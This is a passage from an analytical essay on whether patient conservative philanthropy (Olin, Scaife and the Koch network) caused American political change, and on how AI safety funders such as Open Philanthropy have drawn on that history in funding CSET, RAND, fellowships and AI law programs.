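The law has several other explanations. Welfare had been unpopular long before 1984. The number of families receiving it reached a record in the early 1990s, and many states were already testing work requirements with federal permission. Clinton had promised in 1992 to "end welfare as we know it", partly to show that he was a different kind of Democrat. Republicans then won both houses of Congress in 1994. Clinton vetoed two of their welfare bills before signing the third, less than three months before he faced re-election. If the book had been enough by itself, the law would probably have come under Reagan, who was far more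 receptive to Murray's argument but signed only a modest reform in 1988 that expanded job training.

The best evidence for the book's influence comes from Steven Teles, a historian of the conservative legal movement who had earlier written about welfare politics. He thought there was "no way to overestimate" its effect on the intellectual debate about poverty. That is a large claim, but it concerns the debate, not the vote in Congress. Murray probably made it respectable to say that welfare harmed the people it was supposed to help, so when a Republican Congress and a Democratic president wanted to cut it, they had an argument that didn't sound cruel.

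Most books do not do this, which is a problem for funders. In the early 1990s Scaife gave $175,000 for a book by Elliott Abrams, a former State Department official, on liberal politics and the future of American Jews. Abrams was well known and worked at an established think tank. Kaiser and Chinoy report that the book sold 6,190 copies.

### Fink's production line

Fink first published *The Structure of Social Change* in 1996, after watching universities, think tanks and activist groups compete for grants, each claiming to be the real source of change. Universities produce the big ideas, but a donor may wait decades for results. Think tanks deal with practical policy, but they publish more than anyone can read and count press coverage as success. Activist groups get things done, but they can lose sight of their purpose and compromise too readily.

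Fink answered that a donor should fund all of them, and he borrowed his reason from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Robinson Crusoe at first catches fish with his hands. If he saves enough food to live on for a few days, he can make a net and catch far more. A modern economy does this on a large scale, with some firms extracting raw materials, others turning them into products, and others packaging and selling them to consumers. The longer process produces more, provided that each stage fits the next.

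In Fink's version, the raw materials are theories, mostly from university scholars. Think tanks turn the theories into proposals for real problems. Activist groups put the proposals into terms that citizens understand and build coalitions to press for them. This explains why Koch money went to professors at George Mason, to Cato, and to Citizens for a Sound Economy, an activist group that Fink co-founded in 1984. It also explains the donor's patience, because money spent on theory, like the time Crusoe spent on his net, takes a while to produce results.

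KochDocs, a critical archive, points out that Fink leaves out the politicians, whom Koch also financed and the activist groups pressured. A deeper problem with the comparison is that the netmaker in Hayek's economy learns from prices whether anyone wants more fish, but Fink's essay describes no equivalent of customers who refuse to buy. The same donor pays at every stage, so a think tank can keep producing proposals that few voters want, and the activist group at the end can make them look popular.

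### Donor seminars and Americans for Prosperity

For its first two decades, the Koch network consisted mainly of idea producers and professional advocacy groups. *The Koch Effect*, by the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, traces what the network added after 2000, recording when each organisation began, what it spent and where its staff came from. A journal published a version later in 2016 as *The Koch Network and Republican Party Extremism*.

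In 2003 the Kochs began to hold seminars twice a year for wealthy conservatives. Thirteen people came to the first. A decade later more than 400 were attending, and each paid at least $100,000 to spend a few days at a resort hearing from intellectuals, politicians and the heads of Koch organisations. Pledges came to almost $300 million in 2014. The Democracy Alliance, a similar group of liberal donors founded in 2005, could claim about $69 million for 2013.

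The second addition was Americans for Prosperity (AFP), which replaced Citizens for a Sound Economy after the Kochs split with that group's chairman in 2004. By the end of 2007, AFP employed directors in 19 states that together held half the country's population. Accounts that treat it as a reaction to Barack Obama, who took office in 2009, therefore start too late. By 2015 it had directors in 34 states and was in touch with almost 2.5 million volunteers.

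AFP lobbied legislators, ran advertisements and organised protests both during and between elections. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez think its staff gave it more influence than its advertising did. Of the 58 state directors whose careers they followed, about two thirds had worked for Republican campaigns or officeholders before joining, and close to a third took such jobs afterwards. The directors knew whom to approach in a state capital, and when they moved on, many probably took AFP's priorities with them.

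The Kochs could wait a long time for political change, but they were much less patient with AFP's employees than Olin was with professors. Managers used Koch Industries' methods, including internal audits, and expected each employee to show measurable results. State directors who had left the post had stayed about 21 months on average.

The effect of Americans for Prosperity (AFP) on the Republican Party is hard to measure. Republicans in Congress voted AFP's way 73 percent of the time in 2007 and 88 percent in 2015, but AFP chose which votes to count, and the party was moving right for other reasons too. Total money doesn't explain the party's shift well either. Between 2002 and 2014 the combined budgets of the liberal organisations in the study grew by 75 percent, while those of the conservative ones grew by 29 percent. On the right, control of the money shifted from official Republican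 committees, whose share fell from 53 to 30 percent, to outside donor groups, whose share rose from 6 to 26 percent. *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2022) argues that research on individual billionaires misses this kind of sustained, organised giving.

Volunteers for Americans for Prosperity (AFP) did not elect its leaders or choose its issues, and they supplied only a small part of its money. AFP concentrated on taxes, regulation, health care and unions. Many of its activists wanted less immigration, but AFP avoided the issue as far as it could.

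### The fight over Cato

Unusually for a nonprofit, Cato had shareholders. Charles Koch, David Koch, Crane and Cato's former chairman, William Niskanen, held equal stakes. When Niskanen died in 2011, the Kochs claimed that his shares could not automatically pass to his widow, and in March 2012 they filed a lawsuit that would give them control of the institute if they won.

Many of Cato's scholars and supporters objected publicly. Robert Levy, who then chaired the board, said that David Koch and his advisers had told him they wanted Cato to supply intellectual ammunition for AFP. The Kochs denied wanting to make Cato partisan, but Levy's account matches Fink's model, in which think tanks exist partly to supply activists with ideas. Cato's scholars had spent decades criticising both parties and did not want that role.

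The two sides settled that June. Crane agreed to retire, and a board that chooses its own members replaced the shareholders. The Kochs got a new president but gave up their claim to ownership. After thirty-five years of the family's support, Cato had enough of a reputation and staff of its own to resist them. A funder who wants a durable institution should probably expect it to become able to do the same.

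### The George Mason agreements

At George Mason the Kochs had tried to keep more control. In April 2018, after students had spent years seeking records of donors' gifts, the university released agreements from 2003 to 2011 to fund professors, mostly connected with Mercatus. Some gave donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a role in choosing the professors and judging their work. The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, conceded that the agreements fell short of the standards of academic independence that any gift should meet.

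The agreements left the final hiring decision to the university, and the foundation said it no longer made such agreements. Even so, the disclosure damaged more than the professors in question, because in Fink's model universities contribute scholarship that other people trust. Readers who suspect that a donor helped pick the scholar have reason to discount the research, and so do legislators who receive a think tank's summary of it. Olin had little control over the law schools it funded and was sometimes disappointed by the result, but that lack of control made its professors easier to defend.

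### The Republican turn on trade and immigration

The Kochs' largest loss was inside the party that Americans for Prosperity (AFP) had worked to influence. Charles Koch favours free trade and relatively open immigration. In 2016 Donald Trump won the Republican nomination by attacking both, and the Koch network declined to support him. AFP also could not control where its former staff went to work. Corey Lewandowski, its former director in New Hampshire, ran Trump's campaign for part of that year, as Henry Farrell noted when he interviewed Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez.

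In an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Skocpol later described Trump's presidency as an uneasy combination of elite and popular forces. The Koch network belonged to the elite side, and it still got much of what it wanted. In 2018, Callahan counted the 2017 tax cut and the retreat from regulation among the victories of conservative funders. But when the network campaigned against tariffs that summer, Trump called the Koch brothers "a total joke in real Republican circles".

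Americans for Prosperity's political arm, AFP Action, tried to stop Donald Trump directly in November 2023 by endorsing Nikki Haley for president. It stopped spending on her campaign three months later, after she lost the primary in South Carolina, her home state. Trump returned to office in 2025, imposed tariffs on most imports and began a campaign of mass deportation.

The other side had patient funders too, so this was not simply a case of voters defeating donors. Kaiser and Chinoy reported that Scaife wanted tighter controls on trade and immigration, even though many of the groups he supported did not. SourceWatch's *Richard Mellon Scaife*, a critical profile, reports that the Scaife foundations gave more than $7 million to two groups that want less immigration. The Kochs spent far more on politics overall. But when Trump raised immigration, the subject on which AFP's own activists most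 disagreed with it, AFP had spent twelve years organising conservatives without trying to persuade them about it.

Americans for Prosperity (AFP) now lists immigration among its six main issues. Its website lists chapters in 35 states, one more than the number with paid directors in 2015, so its expansion seems to have stopped about when Trump arrived. It still spends money on Republicans. *GOP's Senate Majority at Risk, Super PAC Warns* (Barron, 2026) reports that the leaders of its super PAC, AFP Action, warned in April 2026 that the party might lose the Senate. They said that for the first time in their polls, voters trusted Democrats more on the economy and inflation, and they urged candidates to talk about the cost of living.

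AFP Action reported $104.9 million in outside spending on the 2026 House and Senate races, all of it for Republicans or against Democrats. By 20 November, only 2 percent of its general-election money in decided races had backed the winner, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Americans for Prosperity Action, INC. (AFP Action)*, a summary of federal filings. The largest sum, $15.2 million, supported Mike Rogers, who lost the Senate race in Michigan. The group spent its money on contested seats in a bad year for Republicans, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the network's ideas. But the group spent that money supporting a party whose president rejected its views on trade and immigration.

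## How much of the change the funding caused

With much the same donors, staff and methods, the Koch network got the tax cut it wanted in 2017 but failed to stop tariffs the next year. Its success therefore depended partly on factors outside the network, and the same was probably true for Olin and Scaife.

People who credit or blame the foundations for the country's move to the right usually rely on one of four explanations. Conservatives may have had more money than their opponents. Their funders may have been more patient. Those funders may have backed better people and used better methods. Or political conditions may have favoured conservatives anyway, so their grantees would have done well under almost any plan.

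### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If money mattered most, the side that spent more should have gained more. If patience mattered most, groups with long support should have outperformed equally promising groups whose donors left early, and patient liberal funders should have succeeded too. If better people and methods mattered most, similar sums spent over similar periods should have produced different results. If political conditions mattered most, the country should have begun to move right before the grants could have had much effect.

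The order of events often fits more than one explanation. In a history that Econlib quotes, Piereson dates the first phase of conservative philanthropy from the mid-1940s to well into the 1970s. Reagan won the presidency after some thirty-five years of such giving. Patient funding may have helped him win, or three decades of grants may have changed little until voters turned against liberal government for other reasons.

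### Who had more money

By most counts, conservatives had less money than the other side. In *War of Ideas*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Andrew Rich compared what foundations gave to public policy institutes in 2002. The fifteen largest American foundations, none of them conservative, gave $136 million. Twelve leading conservative foundations gave about $29.5 million, and twelve roughly comparable progressive ones gave $37 million.

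In *Response*, a reply to critics of his book, Teles (2009) went through a list of the hundred richest American foundations and found only one, Bradley, at number 83, that actively supported conservative policy groups, media and scholars. He thought Scaife would probably qualify too if its foundations reported together. Levine, in *Steve Teles' The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, adds that liberals had far more money for legal scholarship, advocacy and teaching than conservatives ever did, especially counting the salaries of liberal law professors.

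But these comparisons include a lot of money that didn't go toward promoting liberal policy. A professor's salary mostly pays for teaching, and much of the large foundations' money went to institutions such as Brookings, which don't want to take sides. According to Rich, think tanks with no clear ideology spent $319 million in 1996, while conservative ones spent $156 million, more than three times the $48 million that liberal ones spent.

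The conservatives may also have had the most money when it was most useful. The Ford Foundation had been the main supporter of Brookings for several decades, but it cut much of its core funding for think tanks in the 1970s and 1980s. Falling share prices had shrunk the endowments of many large foundations, and some had lost faith in the social programs they had backed. Conservative donors were expanding in the same years. Rich calls their advantage short-lived, because the older foundations returned in the 1990s, but the advantage lasted through Reagan's election and the years when Heritage was establishing itself. So although the amount of money is a poor explanation for the whole period, it is a more plausible one for think tanks around 1980.

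The two sides also spent their money differently. In 2000 the progressive Mott Foundation gave policy institutes slightly more than Bradley did, $7.45 million against $6.53 million, but Bradley gave about $3.8 million as general support and Mott gave $460,000. Heritage spent 20 percent of its budget on public and government affairs in 2002, while Brookings spent 3 percent of its budget on communications in 2004. Those two categories don't match exactly, but the gap is too large for that to explain. These differences show that conservatives used different methods, but not that the methods caused their success.

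### The case for the funders

Piereson, writing as an insider in Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Next Generation*, argues that the funding mattered. He writes that corporate leaders ignored the call to fund conservative ideas, but a handful of foundations answered it. These foundations accepted that an institution might need a decade or more to mature, and persisted while the big liberal foundations outspent them by at least ten to one. By the time Olin was preparing to close, conservatives had a network of think tanks, journals and university programs that had not existed in the 1970s. Even Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator, said conservatives had replaced liberals as "the party of ideas". Miller's farewell to Olin in National Review included a similar tribute, that a foundation doesn't need the resources of Ford or Gates to have great influence.

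If a side with a tenth of the money wins, something other than money must be helping it. The ratio doesn't show what that was, and favourable politics could explain the win as well as patience could.

Liberal critics described the same network to warn against it. In a passage Callahan quotes, Covington wrote in 1997 that mainstream foundations increasingly worked within policy assumptions that conservative funders had helped shape. Both sides had a reason to exaggerate the conservative funders' influence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is. The conservative funders wanted credit and successors, while the critics wanted liberal foundations to give more. Covington told City Limits that even a marginal shift by the major foundations could mean a few million more dollars for liberal policy work. Piereson was more modest in remarks reported in The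 New York Sun's *Saluting James Piereson*, where he said Olin had contributed "in some small way, perhaps".

Some liberals took the warning as advice, and in 2005 at least eighty of them pledged $1 million or more each to build a rival network through the Democracy Alliance. Piereson discussed the plan in *How to waste $80 million* (2005). If the conservatives' method works, it should work for liberals too, but this attempt is a weak test of it. Democrats won the presidency in 2008, but during a financial crisis and after an unpopular war. Teles also thinks the presentation that recruited the donors badly misdescribed what conservatives had done.

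### Trial and error

Teles uses the phrase "myth of diabolical competence" for liberals' mistaken belief that conservatives had a detailed plan, unlimited money and no internal quarrels. In his account, the foundations funded a range of efforts and learned what worked as they went. Even at Harvard, where Olin pushed hardest, the foundation was responding to worried professors and copying a program that already existed elsewhere. Teles advises funders to judge people rather than projects, because a program officer probably can't plan a movement. He and Mark Schmitt later gave the same advice.

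Conservatives had earlier held a similar belief about liberals. In 1969, Paul Weyrich, who later helped found Heritage, attended a meeting of liberal strategists after being invited by mistake. The meeting awed him, according to a review essay in The American Prospect.

The supposed master plan is usually traced to Lewis Powell's 1971 memorandum to the Chamber of Commerce. Schmitt argued in The American Prospect (2005) that people seem to have forgotten the memo soon after a journalist exposed it. Washington Monthly's *The Myth of the Powell Memo* (2016) adds that the institutions conservatives later built had little in common with Powell's plan, which relied mostly on the Chamber itself. The Nation (2024) cites new reporting from the investigative podcast *Master Plan* that challenges Schmitt's account. But even if businessmen read the memo closely, it can't explain much of the later success,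 because the law firms that shared its analysis were the ones that failed.

Teles's account also suggests how a small grant could have a large effect. He thinks Manne's courses persuaded some attendees but mainly made law and economics respectable. Many professors had avoided the field because it seemed strange to them. Once federal judges were willing to spend weeks studying it, law schools could no longer treat it as a fringe idea, and only then could it compete with other ideas on its merits. If Teles is right, the courses also influenced people who never attended, and comparing judges who had taken the course with judges who hadn't yet taken it would miss that influence.

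### Voters who moved first

Schambra spent years in conservative philanthropy, but he credits it with less influence than many of its critics do. In *The Failure of Conservative Philanthropy?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008), he argues that conservatives owed their power to voters whom liberals had driven away. School busing, affirmative action and limits on the police divided the Democrats in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because courts and officials imposed them without consulting the public. White southerners and blue-collar northerners left the party, and evangelicals later joined them.

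Most of the conservative think tanks did not exist when the change began. AEI did, and its president advised Barry Goldwater's losing campaign in 1964, but Goldwater later dismissed the advice as worthless. The election results support Schambra on timing, since Richard Nixon and George Wallace, the segregationist from Alabama, together took about 57 percent of the vote in 1968, five years before Heritage opened.

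Schambra also doubts that policy moved as far as people think, which would leave less change to attribute to the funding. During four supposedly conservative decades, environmental regulation grew, abortion law became far more liberal, Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the federal government paid for the health insurance of a larger share of the population. Teles similarly says that conservatives achieved very little on Social Security, public schools and the environment, where liberal programs had the most defenders. He also cites Somin's view that almost all the state laws passed after *Kelo* were useless, and notes that defenders of the old rules wrote many of them.

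Schambra's verdict, written a week after Barack Obama's election, looks too gloomy about the courts. Elections alone don't explain how the courts changed. Somin thinks the most important finding in Teles's book is that public demand for legal change doesn't produce the lawyers, firms and judges who can bring it about. Three of Nixon's four Supreme Court appointees, including Powell, joined the majority that established a right to abortion in 1973, while all three of Trump's voted to end that right in 2022. In between, the Federalist Society had given Republican presidents a group of candidates whose views they knew much better. The party had also become far more opposed to abortion, so the difference isn't all due to the Society.

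Tushnet (2008), in *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?*, puts more weight on political conditions, linking the conservative legal movement to the decline of the political order that began with the New Deal. He also ranks law and economics in the law schools, Olin's largest budget item, as the least important of the movement's three main parts.

In *How Effective is Conservative Philanthropy?*, a lecture at Duke University, Schambra (2006) does credit the foundations with paying scholars to study the ideas behind the American Constitution, which he says nobody else would have done. Companies would always have paid for free-market economics, he says, and religious leaders would always have defended traditional values. He thinks the constitutional scholarship gave economic and religious conservatives a common language, and that it needed decades of open-ended support, not three-year project grants.

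He offers little evidence that scholarship held the conservative coalition together, but he is right to ask who else would have paid. The judges' course provides the best evidence that any of this giving changed decisions, but corporations also paid for it, so it may have needed Olin's money less than most grantees did.

### The Ford Foundation's patient money

Other foundations funded patiently before the conservative ones did. Schambra describes the conservative network as a modest imitation of what the Carnegie, Rockefeller and Russell Sage foundations had built decades earlier, when they paid for research universities, Brookings and the professional training of lawyers and social workers.

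The closest comparison is Ford's support for liberal public interest law. Under McGeorge Bundy, who became its president in 1966, Ford supported a broad network of liberal law firms and paid for legal clinics in which students represented poor clients. The clinics brought more activists onto law faculties and supplied free labour to the firms, according to the Claremont Review of Books. When critics attacked Ford's grants, leaders of the bar defended them. Heilbrunn reports that Teles credits the liberal legal network as a whole with a marked effect on welfare eligibility, prison conditions, school busing and the legalisation of abortion.

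If long funding helped both Ford and Olin, patience is useful whatever the donor's politics. But Ford also had better timing. The number of full-time law professors grew by nearly 250 percent between 1962 and 1977, just as the best law students were moving left. Olin's center at Harvard opened in 1985, when many of the people hired in those years would have had tenure, and even funding a program for twenty years could not bring back the hiring boom.

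### The grantees people remember

Most accounts of conservative philanthropy are about Heritage, the Federalist Society and a few other successes. This creates a selection problem, and the way the foundations gave makes it worse. In *Conserving a revolutionary tradition*, a speech accepting a prize from the Bradley Foundation, Piereson (2025) says that Olin had no clear plan and tried to help every kind of conservative: "If they succeeded, then we stayed with them."

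Suppose a foundation gives each of a hundred groups a three-year grant. Ten do well for reasons unrelated to the foundation, which then funds those ten for twenty years and drops the rest. A historian who later studies the grants will find that the groups with long funding succeeded and the rest failed, so patience will look very effective even though it made no difference.

Real grants are less clear-cut, since even a successful group may need years of funding to grow. To find out how much of the change the funding caused, a study would have to follow every group that a foundation supported in, say, 1985.

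Teles's book also has a selection problem. Somin points out on The Volokh Conspiracy that most of its main subjects are libertarian organisations or groups that worked on libertarian causes. Teles writes little about religious conservatives' legal institutions, such as Regent Law School and the Rutherford Institute, and acknowledges that their causes made less progress. If he had included more of them, patient conservative funding might have looked less successful.

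### Law faculties, after decades of funding

One way around the problem is to start with a goal that funders pursued for a long time and check whether they reached it. The Federalist Society and its donors, for example, wanted more conservatives on law faculties.

*The Legal Academy's Ideological Uniformity* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2018) matched 10,040 law professors in a 2012 directory to records of political donations. About 64 percent had donated. The paper scored candidates from liberal to conservative based on which candidates shared donors, then gave each professor the average score of the candidates that professor had supported, weighted by gift size. By this measure, 15 percent of the professors were conservative, compared with 35 percent of lawyers. More prestigious schools had fewer conservatives. Professors were still 11 percentage points more liberal than lawyers after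 allowing for differences in background.

The table sets that result beside four earlier studies that Bonica and colleagues summarise. It omits a fifth, which covered only California.

| Professors studied | Measure | Liberal or Democratic | Conservative or Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hires, 1986–1991 | Survey | 75% | 10% |
| Top 100 schools, 1997 | Party identification | 80% | 13% |
| Top 21 schools, 2001–02 | Donations | 81% | 15% |
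| Top 16 schools, 2011–12 | Donations, voter records, résumés and writings | 86% | 14% |
| All schools, 2012 | Donations | 85% | 15% |

A more recent survey, mostly of professors at the top fifty law schools, found that 9 percent called themselves conservative, according to The College Fix's *Only 9 percent of law professors are conservative, study finds*. The samples differ too much for small changes to be meaningful, but they show no sign of a large conservative gain.

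*Ideological Concordance Between Students and Professors* (2024), by Bonica and the same colleagues, measures the trend more directly. Law professors became more liberal over the period, and their students moved left even faster. The data run from 1988 to 2011, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Who's More Liberal, Law Professors or Their Students?* (2025), so they cover most of Olin's law school giving. The average conservative student attended a school where 90 percent of the professors were more liberal than the student.

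Conservatives might have lost more ground without the money, and the effort was small for its target. Raising the conservative share by one percentage point would have taken about a hundred professors, and the Federalist Society's Olin Fellowships had put only 32 people into American teaching posts. The donors did help change one school, George Mason, where Manne had been dean. It had the most conservative faculty in the 2018 study. Teles says Manne also raised its prestige dramatically, but probably failed in his other aim of producing a different kind of graduate.

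The same data suggest why the courts changed when the faculties did not. Among Supreme Court clerks who had donated, 30 percent were conservative, twice the share among professors. Presidents choose the justices, who choose their clerks, but professors choose other professors. Piereson said in his 2025 speech that "the universities are worse". Bonica and colleagues can't tell whether law schools discriminate against conservatives or conservatives prefer other careers. Either way, the foundations could prepare candidates for both kinds of job, but Republican victories put their allies in charge of appointments only in the courts.

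### How good the evidence is

Only the study of the judges' course has a design that can separate cause from coincidence, and it built on weaker kinds of evidence. According to Farrell (2018), Ash and colleagues started from Teles's account of what Manne was trying to do, used public records requests to George Mason to learn which judges had attended, and then analysed their decisions.

Teles relied on interviews and on the conservative organisations' internal documents. The documents are the better source for what funders intended, because they were written before the outcome was known. People interviewed twenty years later may remember more foresight than they had. Both sources can show who paid for what and why, but not what would have happened without the money.

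| Claimed effect | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The economics course led some judges to rule against regulators more often | Causal design | The size of the effect, and whether the course needed Olin |
| Olin spread law and economics through the law schools | Documents and interviews | How far the field would have spread without Olin |
| Olin helped turn the Federalist Society into a national organisation | Documents and interviews | Whether the students would have found another donor |
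| The Society's network changed who became a judge | Documents and interviews on hiring, but mostly sequence for the Supreme Court majority | How much was due to elections, vacancies and a changed party |
| *Losing Ground* helped bring about the 1996 welfare law | Sequence, with testimony about the book's effect on debate | Whether Congress would have acted anyway |
| The foundations moved the country to the right | Sequence | Whether voters would have moved just as far without them |

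The claim that patient funding works better than short grants would rank below most of these. To test it, a researcher would need to compare groups that received long commitments before funders knew which would succeed with similar groups that got only short grants. But Olin usually made long commitments only after a group had done well.

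## How AI safety funders pay for policy work

Open Philanthropy knew this evidence was thin when it began to fund policy work. Karnofsky went ahead partly because of a rough comparison of budgets. He noted that lobbying in the United States cost about $3 billion a year, a tenth of what the world spent on global health aid. A donor who spent $1 billion a year on policy would outspend the eighteen largest American think tanks combined. He thought money probably achieved more in policy than in aid or science, though he acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair.

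One of Karnofsky's examples was a campaign against smoking that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health funder, started in 1991. The foundation was spending about $20 million a year on it by 1993, but tobacco laws and smoking rates hardly changed until after 1996. It eventually spent about $700 million. If the campaign led to ten million fewer smokers, which is near the middle of the range in the foundation's own evaluation, it cost about $70 for each one. That would make it competitive with the best charities Karnofsky knew. He had not checked the figures and used them only to show what a successful campaign might be worth.

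Karnofsky planned to commission histories of well-known successes, and then perhaps to catalogue the policy work of a representative set of foundations. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* (2022) lists studies of health care reform, same-sex marriage and nuclear nonproliferation, among others, but no such catalogue. It also lists the Urban Institute's review of conservative giving to universities, so Open Philanthropy, an AI safety funder, paid for some of the research that people now use to judge the conservative foundations.

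### What Open Philanthropy took from the conservatives

Luke Muehlhauser, who later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, made the most direct link between the conservative foundations and AI safety funding. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) examined how donors had helped young fields grow. He chose the cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016, and he expected to apply the lessons to that field first.

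One of Muehlhauser's cases was neoliberalism, his name for the free-market movement that began with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938. Friedrich Hayek persuaded its members and donors to spend decades winning over academics, journalists and other intellectuals instead of pursuing short-term political aims. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and discredited the economics of the day, the movement had an alternative ready. Muehlhauser called this a victory for a deliberate long-term strategy, but he thought the usual story leaves out the large role of luck and, above all, the role of big business. Free-market policies benefit companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them.

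Muehlhauser warned that the same approach might not work for ideas that don't benefit anyone so rich. AI safety seems to be one of these, since many of the rules its supporters want would cost AI companies money. He also found that American environmentalism had succeeded without such backing, growing quickly in the 1960s and 1970s although it obstructed business. But it depended more on many small donors than on a few large ones, so a single large funder would find it hard to copy.

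His main source on the conservative legal movement was Teles, whose book he thought might be the most impressive of more than fifty histories he had read or skimmed. He concluded that a small group of funders had succeeded because they criticised their joint strategy and changed course. He also passed on Teles's advice that funders who want something different usually have to back new organisations, because existing ones rarely change much. Teles warned that the worst mistake would be to copy the conservatives' organisations exactly, because groups like the Federalist Society were responses to particular weaknesses of the conservative movement.

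Muehlhauser said he had wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and that his impressions of it were more likely to be mistaken than his impressions of bioethics, which he studied in more depth. Karnofsky had consulted Teles too, so Open Philanthropy's view of the conservative funders came largely from one scholar.

Bioethics may be the more encouraging case for an AI funder. Muehlhauser estimated that donors and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. When government commissions and courts later took up medical ethics, bioethicists had done enough work to be accepted as the experts. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984, 84 percent of schools did. He thought the funders had done the obvious things and got lucky.

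He similarly concluded that the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centers, have all been tried and often work. This is a reason to pay for them, but it doesn't help much in deciding how long to pay for them or how much freedom to give the people who run them.

### A university center and the man who ran it

Muehlhauser soon had a chance to apply the lessons. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Muehlhauser was the grant's investigator, the staff member who examines a proposal and makes the case for it. The grant was ten times what Olin gave the Federalist Society in two decades, and inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

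According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the grant's size partly reflected the time a new center needs to get started. Open Philanthropy expected officials to face growing demands to act on AI. It couldn't foresee the details, so it wanted them to have good advisers when the time came. CSET's goals were to follow technology in other countries, write reports and brief officials, and prepare people for policy jobs. None of these goals required a change in law or policy within the five years, so the grant was patient in the same sense as Olin's.

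Open Philanthropy called the grant a "hits-based" bet, meaning that the funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Teles's spread betting uses the same reasoning, but he meant small sums for many people, and this grant gave a very large sum to one team.

Much of the case rested on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz do most of their giving, lists an extra $8 million for CSET that January, while he was still in charge. Its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a larger renewal, made after he had left, of $38.9 million over three years, which brought the total to almost $102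 million.

Dewey Murdick, the new director, told Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, that the first grant had been a risk and that the new one was "validation funding" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). He also said the center now had more freedom to look for the problems that mattered most to Washington. Olin's support often grew in the same way but usually started with much less money.

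The Hoya put CSET's funding from all sources by then at just over $100 million, so nearly all of it had come from Open Philanthropy. AEI's crisis after two funders left in 1986 suggests that relying so heavily on one funder is risky for a think tank. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a three-year, $3 million grant for CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, awarded in 2022. Open Philanthropy's renewal also ran for three years but was more than ten times as large.

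Open Philanthropy also supported Matheny after he became president of RAND, a large research institute that works mainly for the American government. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to spend as he chose, and he used it for a research fund and a program that trains people in technology policy. In October, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he received another $10.5 million, some of which went to RAND's graduate school and a new center for studying China. Four smaller gifts followed, including $6 million that he assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The six gifts totaled $32 million by late 2025, and Open Philanthropy separately gave him $14 million for work on biosecurity.

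These gifts resemble Olin's support for Samuel Huntington's institute at Harvard. The funder trusted Matheny and let him, rather than RAND as an institution, decide how to use the money. This is a very literal application of Teles's advice to judge people, not projects. The drawback is that RAND's new programs may have trouble keeping the money if Matheny leaves, although CSET kept its funding when he left there.

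### Fellows in government

Open Philanthropy first ran its own fellowship to bring technical experts into policy jobs. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of the 2022 group at $2.9 million, which covered training, mentors and grants to fellows and some of their hosts. Open Philanthropy placed the fellows in a Senate subcommittee, the Pentagon's policy office, the health department and think tanks such as Brookings.

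The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, began this work in 2022. Most of its fellows know AI or biotechnology, and they spend a year or two with a congressional committee, a federal department or a think tank, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Granted AI, a database built from tax filings, lists $11.8 million in general support from Good Ventures to Horizon in 2023. The other three foundations it lists as Horizon donors gave $210,000 in total.

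Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. By comparison, about two thirds of the Federalist Society's Olin Fellows went into American teaching posts. The comparison favors Horizon because policy jobs are easier to get than tenure-track ones and few years had passed since its fellows finished. Many fellows in both programs might have found such work anyway.

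Republican officials hired from the Federalist Society because they could infer a lawyer's beliefs from membership. Horizon instead selects fellows for their expertise, which is useful to either party, but employers can infer much less from it about how a fellow would decide a disputed question.

### A small legal program

Olin spent more on law than on any other field, but AI safety funders have spent little on it. The nearest counterpart to Olin's law programs is the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which began as the Legal Priorities Project. Open Philanthropy's *Legal Priorities Project — Litigation Research* lists three early grants: $34,000 to look for promising lawsuits in South Asia, $170,000 for general support and $75,000 for a summer research fellowship.

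LawAI has grown well beyond what those grants could pay for. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its core staff rose from 20 to 28 during the year. It studies American and European law and holds a summer institute a little like Henry Manne's summer seminars for law professors in form. But LawAI is an independent think tank, while Olin put its programs inside law schools, where the professors had tenure and taught future judges.

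Open Philanthropy has made a few grants closer to Olin's approach. It gave $846,000 to the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which builds up AI law as an academic field. It also gave $1.5 million in May 2017 for a fellowship, research and meetings at UCLA, according to its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. UCLA had previously turned down Olin's money.

These five grants total about $2.7 million. Olin spent more than $68 million on law and economics, though it could build on decades of earlier work at Chicago.

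### How the terms compare

The table lists these grants alongside some of the conservative ones, without adjusting for inflation. It also includes a Good Ventures grant, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, to a think tank that works on AI standards and international agreements.

| Funder and recipient | Money | Length and renewal | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olin to the Federalist Society | over $5.5 million | Repeated grants over two decades | Began with set uses, such as travel and a national office |
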